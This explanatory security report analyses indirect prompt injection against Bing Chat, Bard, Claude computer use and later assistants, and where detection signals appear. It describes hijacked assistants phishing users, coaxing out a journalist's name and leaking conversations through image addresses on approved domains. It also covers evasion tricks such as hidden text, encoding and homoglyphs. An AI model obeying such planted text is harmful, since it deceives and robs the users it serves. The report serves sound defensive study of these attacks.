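# Warning signals in the early hijacks of Bing Chat, Bard and Claude's computer use

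## How planted text takes over an assistant, and where the signs appear

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions into a web page, document, email or image, and those instructions change what an AI assistant does when it reads them while working for somebody else. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* and used the attack to steer Microsoft's Bing Chat toward phishing. Later that year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger used a document to make Google's Bard leak part of a conversation. In October 2024, just after Anthropic's Claude gained the ability to operate a computer, Rehberger used a web page to make it download and run malware.

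In this report, a planted instruction is text written by an attacker, and a hijack is the state in which an assistant follows that text instead of its user's request. The three cases are small and well documented, which makes them useful for studying who could notice a hijack and how soon, a question that anyone running such an assistant still faces.

### Why a model obeys a page

A language model processes a single sequence of tokens, which are short fragments of text, and predicts what should come next. That sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, the conversation so far and the web page that the assistant has just fetched. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses software that scores CVs with a model. One candidate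 adds a hidden line telling the model to approve the application. The recruiter meant the CV as material to be judged, but the model processes it as more text in the sequence, including a line that reads like an instruction.

Older systems had the same weakness, and engineers mostly fixed it by separating commands from data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the problem to the telephone network, which once carried its control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could operate the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field. Parameterised queries prevent this by making the database treat whatever arrives in the field as data. David C argues that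 language models have no equivalent and may never get one, because they don't distinguish instructions from data and only predict the next token.

Developers mark where the user's turn and a tool's output each start, and they train the model to give the user more authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a classifier to read, from a model's internal activations, which role the model assigns to a passage. They then relabelled the users' text in 200 real conversations as tool output. Four models still represented it as the user's, with average probabilities between 76 and 88 percent, while the probability for "tool output" never passed 20 percent. The role a model assigns to text therefore depends much more on how the text sounds than on its label, and an attacker can choose how planted text sounds.

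*ASIDE* (2025) proposes building the separation between instructions and data into the model's architecture. It rotates the numerical representation of data tokens, so that instructions and data enter the model in different forms, and reports better separation even without dedicated safety training. This is a step toward the telephone company's remedy, but it does not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query gives. Products on sale still have the problem. Anthropic's current *Computer use tool* documentation warns that Claude in some circumstances follows commands it finds in content, even against the developer's instructions.

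People often confuse indirect injection with jailbreaking, a mix-up Willison (2024) complained about. In a jailbreak, the user tries to talk the model out of its rules, whereas in an indirect injection the user is the victim and has usually asked for something ordinary, such as a summary. The two can overlap, since a planted instruction may itself contain jailbreak text, but they leave evidence in different places. An investigator of an indirect injection who checked only what the user typed would find an innocent request. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants therefore have two separate yes-or-no fields, one on the user's message for a jailbreak attempt and one on each file or other resource the assistant read for an injection found there.

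### What the three assistants could read and do

The version of Bing Chat discussed here ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a sidebar of the Edge browser. It could search the web and, once the user switched on a setting named "Page context", answer questions about the page on screen. Microsoft suggested asking it which wine would go with a recipe. Its replies often included links, and the user decided whether to follow them.

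Bard gained access to private material on 19 September 2023. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) announced that it could draw on Gmail, Docs and Drive, as well as Maps, YouTube and Google's flight and hotel search. A user could ask it to find an old CV in Drive and summarise it in a paragraph. Bard's chat window also displayed images, and it is easy to overlook that a browser fetches these automatically when the product seems only to read and write.

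Claude became a computer-use agent on 22 October 2024, able to read screenshots and operate a computer by mouse, keyboard and typed commands. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) offered the feature to developers as a public beta and called it "at times cumbersome and error-prone". On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9 percent from screenshots alone and 22.0 percent when allowed more steps. An agent that fails most of its tasks will make many stray clicks and reach many dead ends even without an attacker, so odd behaviour alone is weak evidence of a hijack.

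### The chain, and six places to look

Every case follows the same four steps. Someone plants text where an assistant is likely to read it. The assistant reads it, usually during an ordinary request. Its behaviour changes. Then an effect follows: a user lands on a phishing page, a server receives private text, or a program starts. Greshake and colleagues outlined much the same sequence and pointed out that the effect can come through the assistant's tools or through the user, whom the assistant persuades. Of the Bing Chat phishing, the Bard leak and the Claude malware, only the phishing needed a person to click.

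A trace can appear at six observation points along that chain, and no single party holds all six records.

| Observation point | What a record there can contain | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming content | The page, document, email or screenshot that the assistant read | The website or document owner; the assistant's provider, which receives a copy |
| The model itself | Internal activations while the model reads and writes | The provider, or whoever else runs the model |
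| Visible reply | Words, links and images in the chat window | The user and the provider |
| Outgoing web requests | Addresses that the browser or machine contacted, and when | The user or machine owner; the website at the other end |
| Action log | Each click, command or tool call | The machine owner for a computer-use agent; the provider for tools it runs itself |
| User's account | Shared files, sent messages, changed settings | The user and the account's provider; in a company, also the administrator |

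The earliest sign of an attack is in the incoming content, but the user often can't see it. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes tiny text, text in the same colour as its background and hidden page elements, all of which a model can read and a person will miss. The provider is better placed to detect them because, according to Microsoft, Edge sends page information to the assistant with the user's permission. The website owner has the original, but an owner who is the attacker may change or remove it overnight.

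A warning sign can appear inside the model before it writes the first word of its answer. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file and sorted them by how strongly the model represented the planted request as the user's own. The success rate was 2 percent in the lowest band and 70 percent in the highest. This signal is evidence that the hijack is taking hold, not just that suspicious text is present. But only someone who can read the model's internals can detect it, and the experiments used models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, none of which were the ones behind Bing Chat, Bard or Claude's computer use.

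The visible reply is the one record that the user sees without trying. It also persists in Copilot in Edge, Bing Chat's successor, where Microsoft stores a signed-in user's queries and responses until the user deletes them. Web requests are harder to see. *Hacking Google Bard*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes a demonstration in which the browser automatically fetched an image address containing the user's words, which the attacker then logged. The victim's trace of the leak was in browser traffic, which few people ever inspect.

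When Claude uses a computer, it requests each click or keystroke, and the developer's application carries it out and returns the result. This puts the machine owner in a strong position, because the application can log everything and can stop an action before it happens. Under the policy for commercial customers in Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?*, Anthropic also receives the screenshots and by default deletes them within 30 days. An investigation that begins after that may have only the machine owner's copy.

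Most signs in a user's account are effects of the hijack, such as a message the user never wrote, but a cause can appear there too. Embrace The Red noted that an attacker can share a Google Doc with someone without their consent, so an unfamiliar file in Drive might appear before the hijack.

Even one provider's records may be stored in several places. According to TechInformed's report on Microsoft's incident-response playbook, the audit logs show who used Copilot, when, and with which files, but investigators must get the full text of prompts and replies from another system. David C recommends logging enough to catch suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. He also recommends paying attention to failed calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. The early cases partly support this. The Bard attack took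 ten tries, and the first attempts to make Claude fetch the malware failed. However, those failures happened in the researcher's own sessions. If an attacker rehearsed in the same way, the victim's logs would contain only the version that worked, and only the provider could have seen the earlier attempts.

### When a sign is worth an alarm

A signal is something recordable that is more common in a hijacked session than in an ordinary one. A link in a Bing Chat reply is not a signal, because ordinary replies were also full of links.

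In an invented example, a detector checks 1,010 conversations, 10 of them hijacked and 1,000 harmless, and flags every reply that asks the user to sign in somewhere. It flags 8 of the hijacked conversations and 40 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of real attacks that it flags, is 80 percent. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, is 4 percent. The sign is a good signal because it is twenty times as common in hijacked conversations as in harmless ones, but the detector's precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, is 8 out of 48, or about 17 percent.

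If the same 10 hijacks are mixed into 100,000 harmless conversations, recall and the false-alarm rate don't change, but the detector raises 4,008 alarms, of which only 8 are real. Precision drops to 0.2 percent, and somebody would have to read about 500 alarms to find each attack. Because precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are, a precision figure from a test set packed with attacks is a poor guide to how a product will perform in daily use.

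Whether a warning sign can prevent harm depends on when it appears. A scan that finds the planted instruction before the model reads the page can stop the attack before it starts. If a reply contains a suspicious request, the user can still refuse. But if an image address contains private words, requesting the image leaks them. A log records this too late to prevent the leak, though it can help an investigator work out what was sent and where. An action log can prevent harm only if someone checks an entry before the application carries it out. Anthropic tells developers who want human confirmation to ask for it before each consequential action, because Claude can now send several actions at once and finish a multistep job within one turn.

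### What the evidence can bear

All three cases are researchers' demonstrations. Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat by opening local files containing their text beside the sidebar, and planted nothing on public websites. They did not measure success rates, which they considered difficult in a live conversation with a user. Their remark that the planted text often worked on the first attempt is a useful impression, but not a measured rate. Rehberger, who credits Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake as collaborators on the Bard leak, reported it to Google on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed on 19 October that it had fixed the problem. For Claude, Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* describes an educational demo in which Rehberger supplied the malicious page, the malware and the server that the malware reported to.

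Most of this evidence comes from single runs that were published because they succeeded. They are good evidence that a hijack was possible and of the traces it left on that occasion. Nobody ran a detector over both the hijacked sessions and a matching set of ordinary ones, so the recall, false-alarm rate and precision of those traces can't be calculated. The runs also don't show how often real attackers tried the same thing.

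## Signs in the conversation when Bing Chat was steered toward phishing

Greshake and colleagues first tried their attacks on mock-up assistants, which they had built before products like Bing Chat existed, and then on Bing Chat itself. They could not examine its inner workings because Microsoft had not published full details. They put the planted instruction in an HTML comment in local files that they opened beside the Edge sidebar. Browsers don't display these comments, which programmers use for notes in a page's code, so a user would have seen nothing odd. The attacks often worked in more than one of Bing Chat's three modes, "creative", "balanced" and "precise".

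### What Bing Chat wrote

In the phishing test, the planted instruction was for Bing Chat to persuade the user that they had won an Amazon gift card and had to sign in to claim it. Bing Chat announced the prize, offered a link and added, "Hurry up, this offer is valid only for a limited time." The researchers had not told it how to persuade the user. In a related test, they asked it only to get the user to follow a link, and it described the link as an urgent browser security update that would protect the user from hackers. Because Bing Chat improvised such details, an investigator who searched the page for the scam's exact wording would not have found it.

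In another test, the researchers tried to make Bing Chat get the user's real name. They imagined a government that wanted to identify journalists or whistleblowers and could plant text on pages such people were likely to visit. Playing the user, they asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had plans for tomorrow. The user replied that they only had work, and Bing Chat asked what kind of work it was and whether they enjoyed it. When the user mentioned being a journalist, Bing Chat asked what topics they wrote about and whether they used a pen name or their real name.

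After the user shared an article and a name, Bing Chat offered a link to an exclusive online community, along with an access code it said it had made from the name. The code was a scrambled version of the name and was part of the link's address. When the user asked what the link was, Bing Chat praised the community at more length and urged the user to click.

The same team also built a demonstration web page, *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate*, whose planted instruction was ordinary text at font size zero. According to Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say*, when a user opened the chat beside this page, it apologized in pirate dialect, saying that the regular Bing Chat was down and an unrestricted bot was filling in. The planted instruction told the bot to find out the user's real name. The researchers called the accent optional, so a real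 attacker could have left out the most conspicuous sign in any of these conversations. They also showed that Bing Chat could ask for an email address or credit card details, in one case saying it was about to place an order for the user.

### What was there to notice

Microsoft could have noticed the planted text before Bing Chat replied, but a user would have had to open the page's code to see it. Hidden text that a model reads is a reason to look closer, though it isn't proof of an attack, since ordinary pages also have many comments hidden in their code.

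Kai Greshake told Vice that Bing Chat read some content from the current tab when a sidebar conversation began, although Microsoft had not made clear how Bing Chat selected that content. The hijack then lasted longer than a user might expect, until they had cleared the conversation and closed the page. An investigator should therefore start with the page that was open when the conversation began, which may not be the one on screen when a suspicious link appears.

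The first sign the user could see was Bing Chat bringing up a subject nobody had raised, such as a gift card after a question about the weather. Nothing in the conversation pointed to the planted page as the cause, because the user only had to have it open while chatting and did not have to ask about it.

Bing Chat could also behave strangely without an attacker. Its unsettling replies alarmed the public soon after its launch, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Microsoft was also exploring advertisements in the chat, so a user could have mistaken an attacker's unrequested offer for an ad. A sudden change of subject was therefore a weaker sign of an attack in 2023 than it seems in hindsight.

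A request for card details is suspicious at once, but the journalist's conversation is harder to judge because each question was one that a friendly chatbot might have asked. A question about tomorrow's plans, for example, follows naturally from talk of tomorrow's weather. The questions were suspicious only when taken together, because every answer led to a more personal question and Bing Chat needed none of the information to do what the user had asked. The researchers also saw it return to the subject later if the user did not give a name the first time. Repeated requests for an unnecessary detail are better evidence than a single request, but they take several turns to build up, and by then the user may have revealed a good deal.

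Urgency is a familiar mark of fraud, and here it appeared early enough to be useful, before the user had clicked on anything. The link also gave a warning before the click. Bing Chat could format links in Markdown, which separates a link's label from its address, so an innocent label could hide a phishing address. Ordinary links have labels too, so the warning sign was a mismatch between label and address, such as an Amazon prize that required the user to sign in at an address that did not belong to Amazon. A user could find this by checking the address before clicking, and Microsoft could have compared the label and address automatically. In the journalist's case, Bing Chat said that it had made the code from the user's name, which was an unusually clear hint that the link would pass the name on.

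Bing Chat also usually displayed its search terms, so a search unrelated to the user's question would have stood out. Greshake and colleagues saw this display as a way for users to catch an attack. When they tested a planted instruction that spoiled Bing Chat's searches, they had Bing Chat replace letters with others that looked the same, so that the displayed terms would still seem right. A person would have missed the change, but a program could have found it by comparing the characters with those in the user's question.

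Bing Chat's searches could also show which way a hijack was steering the conversation. In one test, the researchers asked Bing Chat to give no answers from *The New York Times*. When a user asked for the news, the newspaper appeared among the links but not in the summary. When the user asked why the newspaper was untrustworthy, Bing Chat searched for material to support the claim. A user could have noticed the omission by comparing the links with the summary.

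The four tests in which Bing Chat delivered a link produced quite different sets of signs:

| Test | Unrequested subject | Pressure on the user | The link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card | A prize | A limited-time offer | A phishing address under a harmless label |
| Journalist's name | The user's plans, work and name | An exclusive invitation | An address containing the scrambled name |
| Browser update | A security warning | Urgency and an official tone | A supposed update |
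| Extra source | None | None | A third link after two genuine search results |

The extra source came from a planted instruction for Bing Chat to include a link in its answers wherever it suited the topic. The user had asked for information and received it with sources, as usual, so nothing in the wording would have given the attack away. Only checking the link, or the page that Bing Chat had read, could have revealed it. Most of the other visible signs came from the model's persuasive language, which an attacker could do without.

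### The filter that did not read web pages

Microsoft already had a detector for jailbreak prompts. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed one, but obeyed a similar prompt when it read it on a web page. Greshake and colleagues concluded from this that Microsoft seemed to filter what users typed and what Bing Chat wrote, but not what it read.

The planted instructions for the gift card and the journalist's name both claimed that Bing Chat's usual rules no longer applied, which is typical of a jailbreak. Checking the page for such claims was probably the best missed opportunity in the case, because it might have raised an alarm before Bing Chat wrote anything.

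When a hijacked Bing Chat started to answer a plainly forbidden question, the filter on replies deleted the answer partway through. But Bing Chat did not end the session or discard the page that contained the planted instruction, and it stayed in the role the instruction had given it. The filter would probably not have caught a gift-card offer, because offering a prize is not forbidden.

The typed-text filter might not have worked as well on pages. The researchers encoded one planted instruction, and Bing Chat decoded and followed it, so a filter looking for familiar phrases might have missed it. False alarms would also have been a problem. The data pirate page showed its planted text as a picture, because Bing Chat could otherwise have read it there and followed it, but Vice's article quoted part of the same text as ordinary text. A simple filter can confuse a news report about an attack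 with the attack itself, and ending the conversation each time would have cut off people who were reading about computer security. Later detectors of planted text face the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

Greshake and colleagues also suggested having a second model look for signs of an attack without reading the web page, so that the planted text could not hijack it too. They thought it might recognise some scams. For example, a gift-card offer in reply to a question about the weather looks wrong whatever the page contained. The second model would do worse with a false summary, which it could not check without reading the source. It would presumably also have trouble with the extra source, where the reply looked normal.

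### How much users could be expected to catch

Both the phishing and the search for a name needed the user's help. In the gift-card scam, the user had to click a link and then type a password into a fake sign-in page, and the journalist first had to reveal a name. Bing Chat also had a separate leak through image addresses that needed no click, but in these conversations the user had time to stop. Some of Bing Chat's replies made stopping easy. Greshake and colleagues admit that the model could be blatant when it asked for personal details or pushed a malicious link, and sometimes gave answers few people would believe.

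They still argue that users "can not be relied upon to observe every sub-operation" of such an assistant. They say people could protect themselves by checking what it writes very carefully. But an assistant that searches, reads and summarises does much of its work out of sight. People also had years of experience with phishing emails but almost none with a search engine that tried to deceive them, so they might trust it more than an email.

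The transcripts don't show how many people would have been fooled, because the researchers played the user and knew what was coming when they typed in the journalist's name. The transcripts are good evidence of what Bing Chat wrote, but little evidence of what an unsuspecting person would have done next. The researchers ran no user study and left measuring success rates to future work. They explained that a proper test would have to cover different opening questions, repeat each attack many times with varied wording, and follow conversations over several turns to see whether the deception held up. It was hard to guarantee that even their own tests could be repeated exactly, since they had no control over the settings of Bing Chat's model and the product kept changing.

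The available evidence suggests that relying on users is a poor defence. Many people would probably have been suspicious of the gift card, but a scammer who reaches thousands of readers needs only a few to believe it. The extra source is a more serious problem, because even a careful reader had no obvious reason to suspect that reply.

### Microsoft's response

The researchers reported their findings to Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft told Vice that it was aware of the report and was "taking appropriate action to help protect customers". It said the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge, which it was still improving before general release. It also advised customers to be careful when giving out sensitive personal information. OpenAI did not respond to Vice's request for comment.

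It is fair to say that fewer people were exposed at the time because this was a preview version, but that was less reassuring about the future, since Microsoft was preparing the feature for everybody. The advice to customers would have helped against a request for card details, but it left detection to the customers, who had the least information.

*Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate* also reports that Microsoft stopped Bing Chat from taking in content from GitHub Pages domains, the free website hosting service the researchers used for their demonstration. This is the researchers' account, not a Microsoft announcement, and the page doesn't date the change. Such a block prevents attacks from those addresses without detecting them, so it produces no alarm to investigate. It also shuts out every harmless site on the service. Greshake told Vice that an attacker did not need to control a website,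 because the planted text could be in a comment posted on a platform.

### Phishing links in ChatGPT, 2026

Three years later, the security company Permiso showed that text on a web page could still put a phishing link into a trusted chat window. In a test described in *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, Permiso added an instruction to a software project's GitHub page, opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's option to have ChatGPT summarise it. ChatGPT summarised the project properly, then immediately added an alert about a new device joining the user's account, with a link to click. Permiso got the same result with an ordinary web page that it hosted itself. It stressed that Firefox was not at fault, because the browser only passed on the page's content.

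As with Bing Chat, the clearest sign was a subject the user hadn't asked about, since an account alert doesn't belong in the summary of a software project. But the context was reassuring, because the user had asked for a summary and got a good one, and the alert was formatted like the rest of the reply. No label showed that the link came from the page.

In another version, the reply contained a QR code. Scanning it would open the attacker's site on the user's phone, so checking the address or using a password manager on the desktop would not have helped. ChatGPT's window also loaded the image automatically, so the attacker learned when the reply appeared and from which internet address, even if the user never scanned the code.

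Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher behind the work, argues that the chat window is a better place for a defence than the model. In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Ahmeti proposes that the window track where content came from. It would display links from a summarised page differently from the assistant's own, would not load outside images automatically, and would treat a QR code as a web address. This would give users a sign that does not depend on clumsy wording. It might have exposed the extra source in Bing Chat, which came from the open tab while the two links above it came from search. Users would still have to pay attention to the label, and Permiso's disclosure includes no test of whether they do.

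OpenAI had introduced a protection for links some months earlier, but it was designed to stop private information from leaking out inside a web address, not to stop phishing. In *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell explain that before ChatGPT loads an address automatically, the system checks whether an independent index of the public web already contains that exact address. If not, ChatGPT looks for another site or shows the user a warning. They say this does not guarantee that a page is trustworthy or that a site won't try to manipulate the user. A phishing link doesn't need to contain private information, because the victim supplies it after clicking.

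Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April 2026. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the problem from the details given. On 1 May, Permiso sent a fuller report with screenshots and clearer steps. OpenAI classed this report as not applicable, and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate label suggests that OpenAI had already heard of the issue from someone else, but not that it had decided to fix it. Permiso asked on 7 May to discuss the impact further and published three weeks later.

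Two days after publication, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) concluded from this timeline that OpenAI had apparently not fixed the problem. It advised readers to distrust links, images and QR codes in AI summaries unless they could verify the source. Expert Insights' *ChatGPT Can Be Tricked Into Delivering Phishing Links From Any Web Page* (2026) had asked OpenAI for comment but had no answer to report on 1 June. On 18 September, OpenAI fixed another ChatGPT flaw that attackers could have used for phishing, but that flaw was in the preview of web code inside a chat, not in page summaries, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). As of early December 2026, there is no public confirmation of a fix for ChatGPhish, so the attack may still work.

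## Signs in the web requests when Bard leaked a conversation

The leak that Rehberger demonstrated in Bard relied on an image. Unlike a phishing link, it didn't need a click, because browsers load images automatically.

When an assistant includes an image in a reply, it usually writes only the image's web address, and the browser requests the picture from the server at that address. An address can also carry text, just as the address of a search results page usually contains the words the user typed. Servers commonly log the addresses that browsers request. In an image-address leak, a planted instruction makes the assistant put private text into the address of an image. When the reply appears, the browser requests the image, and the text ends up in a log that the attacker can read.

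The user sees the reply too late to stop this, but the assistant's provider can inspect the address before the reply reaches the browser.

### The delay in the Bing Chat leak

Rehberger had reported the same kind of leak in Bing Chat on 8 April 2023. Embrace The Red describes an instruction planted on a web page, which an attacker could have placed there through a comment or an advertisement. The instruction hijacked Bing Chat as soon as the user started chatting beside the page, but the image appeared only after two turns of conversation. The image's address contained an encoded summary of the page and the conversation, along with a secret from further down the page.

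Rehberger added the delay to show how much control an attacker had, but it also separated the planted text from the suspicious request in the record. An investigator who read only the message just before the request would have seen an innocent question, and a detector that judged each turn separately would have had the same problem. Connecting the request to the planted text would have required the whole conversation and a copy of every page that Bing Chat had read.

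On 15 June, Microsoft notified Rehberger of a fix, and the old tests stopped working. The fix included a list of approved domains. A website can send the browser a Content Security Policy, which can list the sites a page may load images from, and the browser then blocks images from anywhere else. Microsoft's list still allowed four Bing domains, which Bing Chat needed for tasks such as displaying pictures it had created.

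Bing Chat also seemed to have blacklisted Rehberger's test domain, so Rehberger planned to use another one for future tests. A real attacker could do the same. An approved-domain list is stronger than a blacklist because it also blocks images from unknown servers, but it offers no protection if an attacker can receive data through a domain on the list.

### Why Bard's request looked trustworthy

Bard also had a list of approved domains, which blocked the image at first, but the researchers soon got past the block. Singh reports in *How a Prompt Injection Vulnerability Led to Data Exfiltration*, an article for the security company HackerOne, that Rehberger, Thacker and Greshake demonstrated the leak less than 24 hours after Bard gained access to users' Google files and email.

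In the demonstration, the user typed some text to Bard and then brought a shared Google Doc into the conversation. The document was made to look like a notice from a legal department and contained a planted instruction for Bard to write an image address containing the first 20 words of the conversation. Bard did so, the browser requested the image, and Rehberger received the words.

The receiving address was on a Google domain that Google had approved for images, so the domain would not have looked suspicious. A user who checked it would have seen Google's name, and a company's security staff would have expected Bard to contact Google anyway. Browsers also encrypt most web traffic, so staff watching the network would normally have seen the domain but not the words in the rest of the address.

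### Signs from the document to the request

The first sign in the incoming content was a document from outside. This is weak evidence by itself, since colleagues and clients share documents all the time, but the text was more suspicious. It contained an instruction to print exact wording and nothing else, which would be out of place in a real legal notice. It also contained the image address that later appeared in Bard's reply with the user's words added. Google had both the document and the reply, so it could have compared them.

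Bard's visible reply was unrelated to the user's conversation. It announced that an injection had succeeded, displayed an image the user hadn't requested and ended with a thank-you. The announcement made the demonstration easy to follow, but a real attacker would have no reason to include it.

In a later study, *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) gave an agent some sensitive data and a tool for making web requests, then asked it to summarise pages that contained planted instructions. Over 480 runs, the agent sent data out about 89 percent of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95 percent of the successful attacks. The agent used a small open model and had the sensitive data in plain view, so the 89 percent figure doesn't reliably indicate how often commercial products would leak data. The 95 percent figure is more relevant to Bard because it measures how often checking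 the reply fails to detect a leak.

The strongest sign was in the outgoing web request, because an image address would not normally contain 20 consecutive words from the user's conversation. The request was also the best record of what the attacker had obtained. Google was unusually well placed to detect the leak because it produced the reply and ran the domain that received the request. In most leaks, the attacker holds the receiving domain's records.

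The document might still have been in the user's Drive after the leak. Drive shows who owns a shared file, so an investigator could have traced the document to the attacker's account, unless the attacker had already withdrawn it.

The blocked images might also have left a record, because a browser that refuses an image under a Content Security Policy can report the refusal to the website if the website has requested such reports. Bard's ordinary replies should rarely have contained images that Google's policy blocked, so a cluster of refusals from one account would have been worth investigating. It could have revealed an attacker testing the attack before using it on a victim.

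### Three checks on the Bard request

Suppose Google had run three checks on the image address before the reply reached the browser. Nobody tested this, so the results here are inferred from the published demonstration.

If the first check was whether the domain was approved, it would have raised no alarm. The domain was on the list.

Checking the requested address for text from the conversation would have raised an alarm. The check would have had to allow for small changes, such as plus signs in place of spaces, but the user's words were otherwise readable. But harmless addresses also repeat what users type. Someone who asks for pictures of a red kite may well get an image with "red-kite" in its address. Requiring a longer run of matching words would avoid most of these false alarms and still catch the Bard request.

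This check would be less reliable against other leaks. It would have missed the Bing Chat text unless it decoded the address first. Lan and colleagues found that splitting the data across several requests reduced their measure of leakage in a single request by 73 percent, so a check that looks at one address at a time can miss a leak that is obvious from the whole session.

The remaining check, whether anyone had seen the exact address before, would also have raised an alarm. Bard had just made the address from this user's words, so it should not have existed anywhere on the public web. Encoding the private text would not defeat this check, because it doesn't have to recognise the text.

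The drawback is that many harmless addresses are also new, such as the address of a picture an assistant has just generated or a photo in the user's own files. Bard was supposed to work with private files, so Google would probably have needed exceptions. An exception for Google's own domains would have let the leak through again.

### What is known of Google's fix

Google confirmed the fix on 19 October 2023, a month after the report, in reply to a question from Rehberger, who hoped to show the leak at the Ekoparty security conference. The fix may therefore have been made earlier.

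Google did not explain what it had changed. Embrace The Red reported that the list of approved domains was the same and that Bard still displayed images, and inferred that Google had added a filter to stop Bard from inserting data into image addresses. If so, Google moved from checking only the domain to something closer to the check for conversation text. In November 2023, Willison wondered how well the fix would withstand variations of the attack, which is hard to judge from outside Google without knowing what the filter detects.

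### More leaks through approved domains

More than two years later, an approved Google domain caused the same problem in Superhuman, an email service with an AI assistant. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, which the security company PromptArmor published on 12 January 2026, describes a test in which a user asked the assistant to summarise recent mail. One email contained a planted instruction, and the user did not need to open it. The assistant put text from the other emails into an image address on a Google domain that Superhuman had approved, and the attacker could read what arrived there. Willison identified the rule approving that domain as the root cause.

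The Bard demonstration had leaked 20 words, while a single Superhuman reply leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor also extracted the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical information. The browser's network log showed the email details inside the image address. An address that holds whole emails is far longer than most image addresses, so even a length limit might have raised an alarm.

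PromptArmor reported the problem on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday. Correcting the list would not have been enough, because the assistant's web search could open any address, including one containing private text. Superhuman Go, another of the company's products, loaded an image from the attacker's server. The image was a single grey pixel, which shows that an "unexpected image" may be hard for the user to notice.

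Microsoft also had trouble with approved domains. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a leak that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for workplace email and documents. An instruction planted in an email started the leak, and an image request carried the data through an approved Microsoft domain to the attacker. The victim saw what looked like a broken image. The paper's subtitle calls this the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system, although the Bing Chat and Bard leaks had not needed a click either. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that attackers had used it.

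In 2026, researchers at Varonis found another leak in the enterprise version of Copilot. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that the attack started with a click on a malicious link and used Bing to get past the approved-domain list. The Next Web pointed out that ordinary link filters were unlikely to flag the link because it was on a genuine microsoft.com domain. Domain reputation therefore didn't protect against either the incoming link or the outgoing data. The image loaded while Copilot's reply was still appearing, so a check on the finished reply would have come too late.

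The three checks would probably have given different results for the Bing Chat, Bard and Superhuman leaks. These are again inferences from the published accounts:

| Leak | Is the domain approved? | Does the address contain conversation text? | Has the address been seen before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Alarm, once Microsoft had a list | Alarm only if the check decodes the text | Alarm |
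| Bard, 2023 | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Superhuman, 2025 | No alarm | Alarm only if the check includes emails the assistant read | Alarm |

The Superhuman result matters for any assistant with access to private files. The user had typed only a request for a summary, so comparing the address with the user's words would have found no match. A check would have had to compare the address with everything the assistant had read.

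### How vendors now treat images and links

According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini, Bard's successor, does not display images from external addresses. It still allows links, but removes those flagged as dangerous by Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying unsafe sites, and leaves a note saying so. The user also sees a security notice when a defence against planted instructions stops something. These messages are clearer signs than anything the Bard user had, though Safe Browsing may not recognise a harmful link on a respectable domain.

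Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a central system applies Google's rules for web addresses, and that updating its settings is faster than retraining a model. Tenable, a security company, reports in *The Trifecta* that its researchers encountered these restrictions when Gemini filtered images and links, so they looked for a leak through Gemini's tools instead.

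Microsoft wrote in 2025 that it prefers defences that guarantee a particular attack will fail over those that only make it less likely to succeed. After Rehberger reported an image leak, Microsoft blocked the technique and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. But EchoLeak and SearchLeak show that such a guarantee can be narrow, because a browser can enforce a list of approved domains perfectly and still send data to an attacker through a service on the list.

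OpenAI has moved away from judging links by their domain. It argues that lists of trusted sites are inadequate because a trusted site can redirect a request elsewhere, and because strict lists cause so many false alarms that people learn to click through the warnings. Its link check, described earlier, looks for the exact address in an independent web index. The index has no access to conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a user's private text. For other links, OpenAI may warn the user that the address could include information from the conversation.

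OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this system, called Safe Url, as meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. Checking for a known address therefore largely serves the same purpose as checking for private text, without having to find the text.

Rehberger reported the image leak to OpenAI nearly three years before OpenAI published its explanation of the new protection. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he calls the protection a significant improvement but says that small leaks are still possible, because the assistant can convey information through its choice of public addresses. One proposed remedy is to stop the assistant from visiting the same address more than once in a session.

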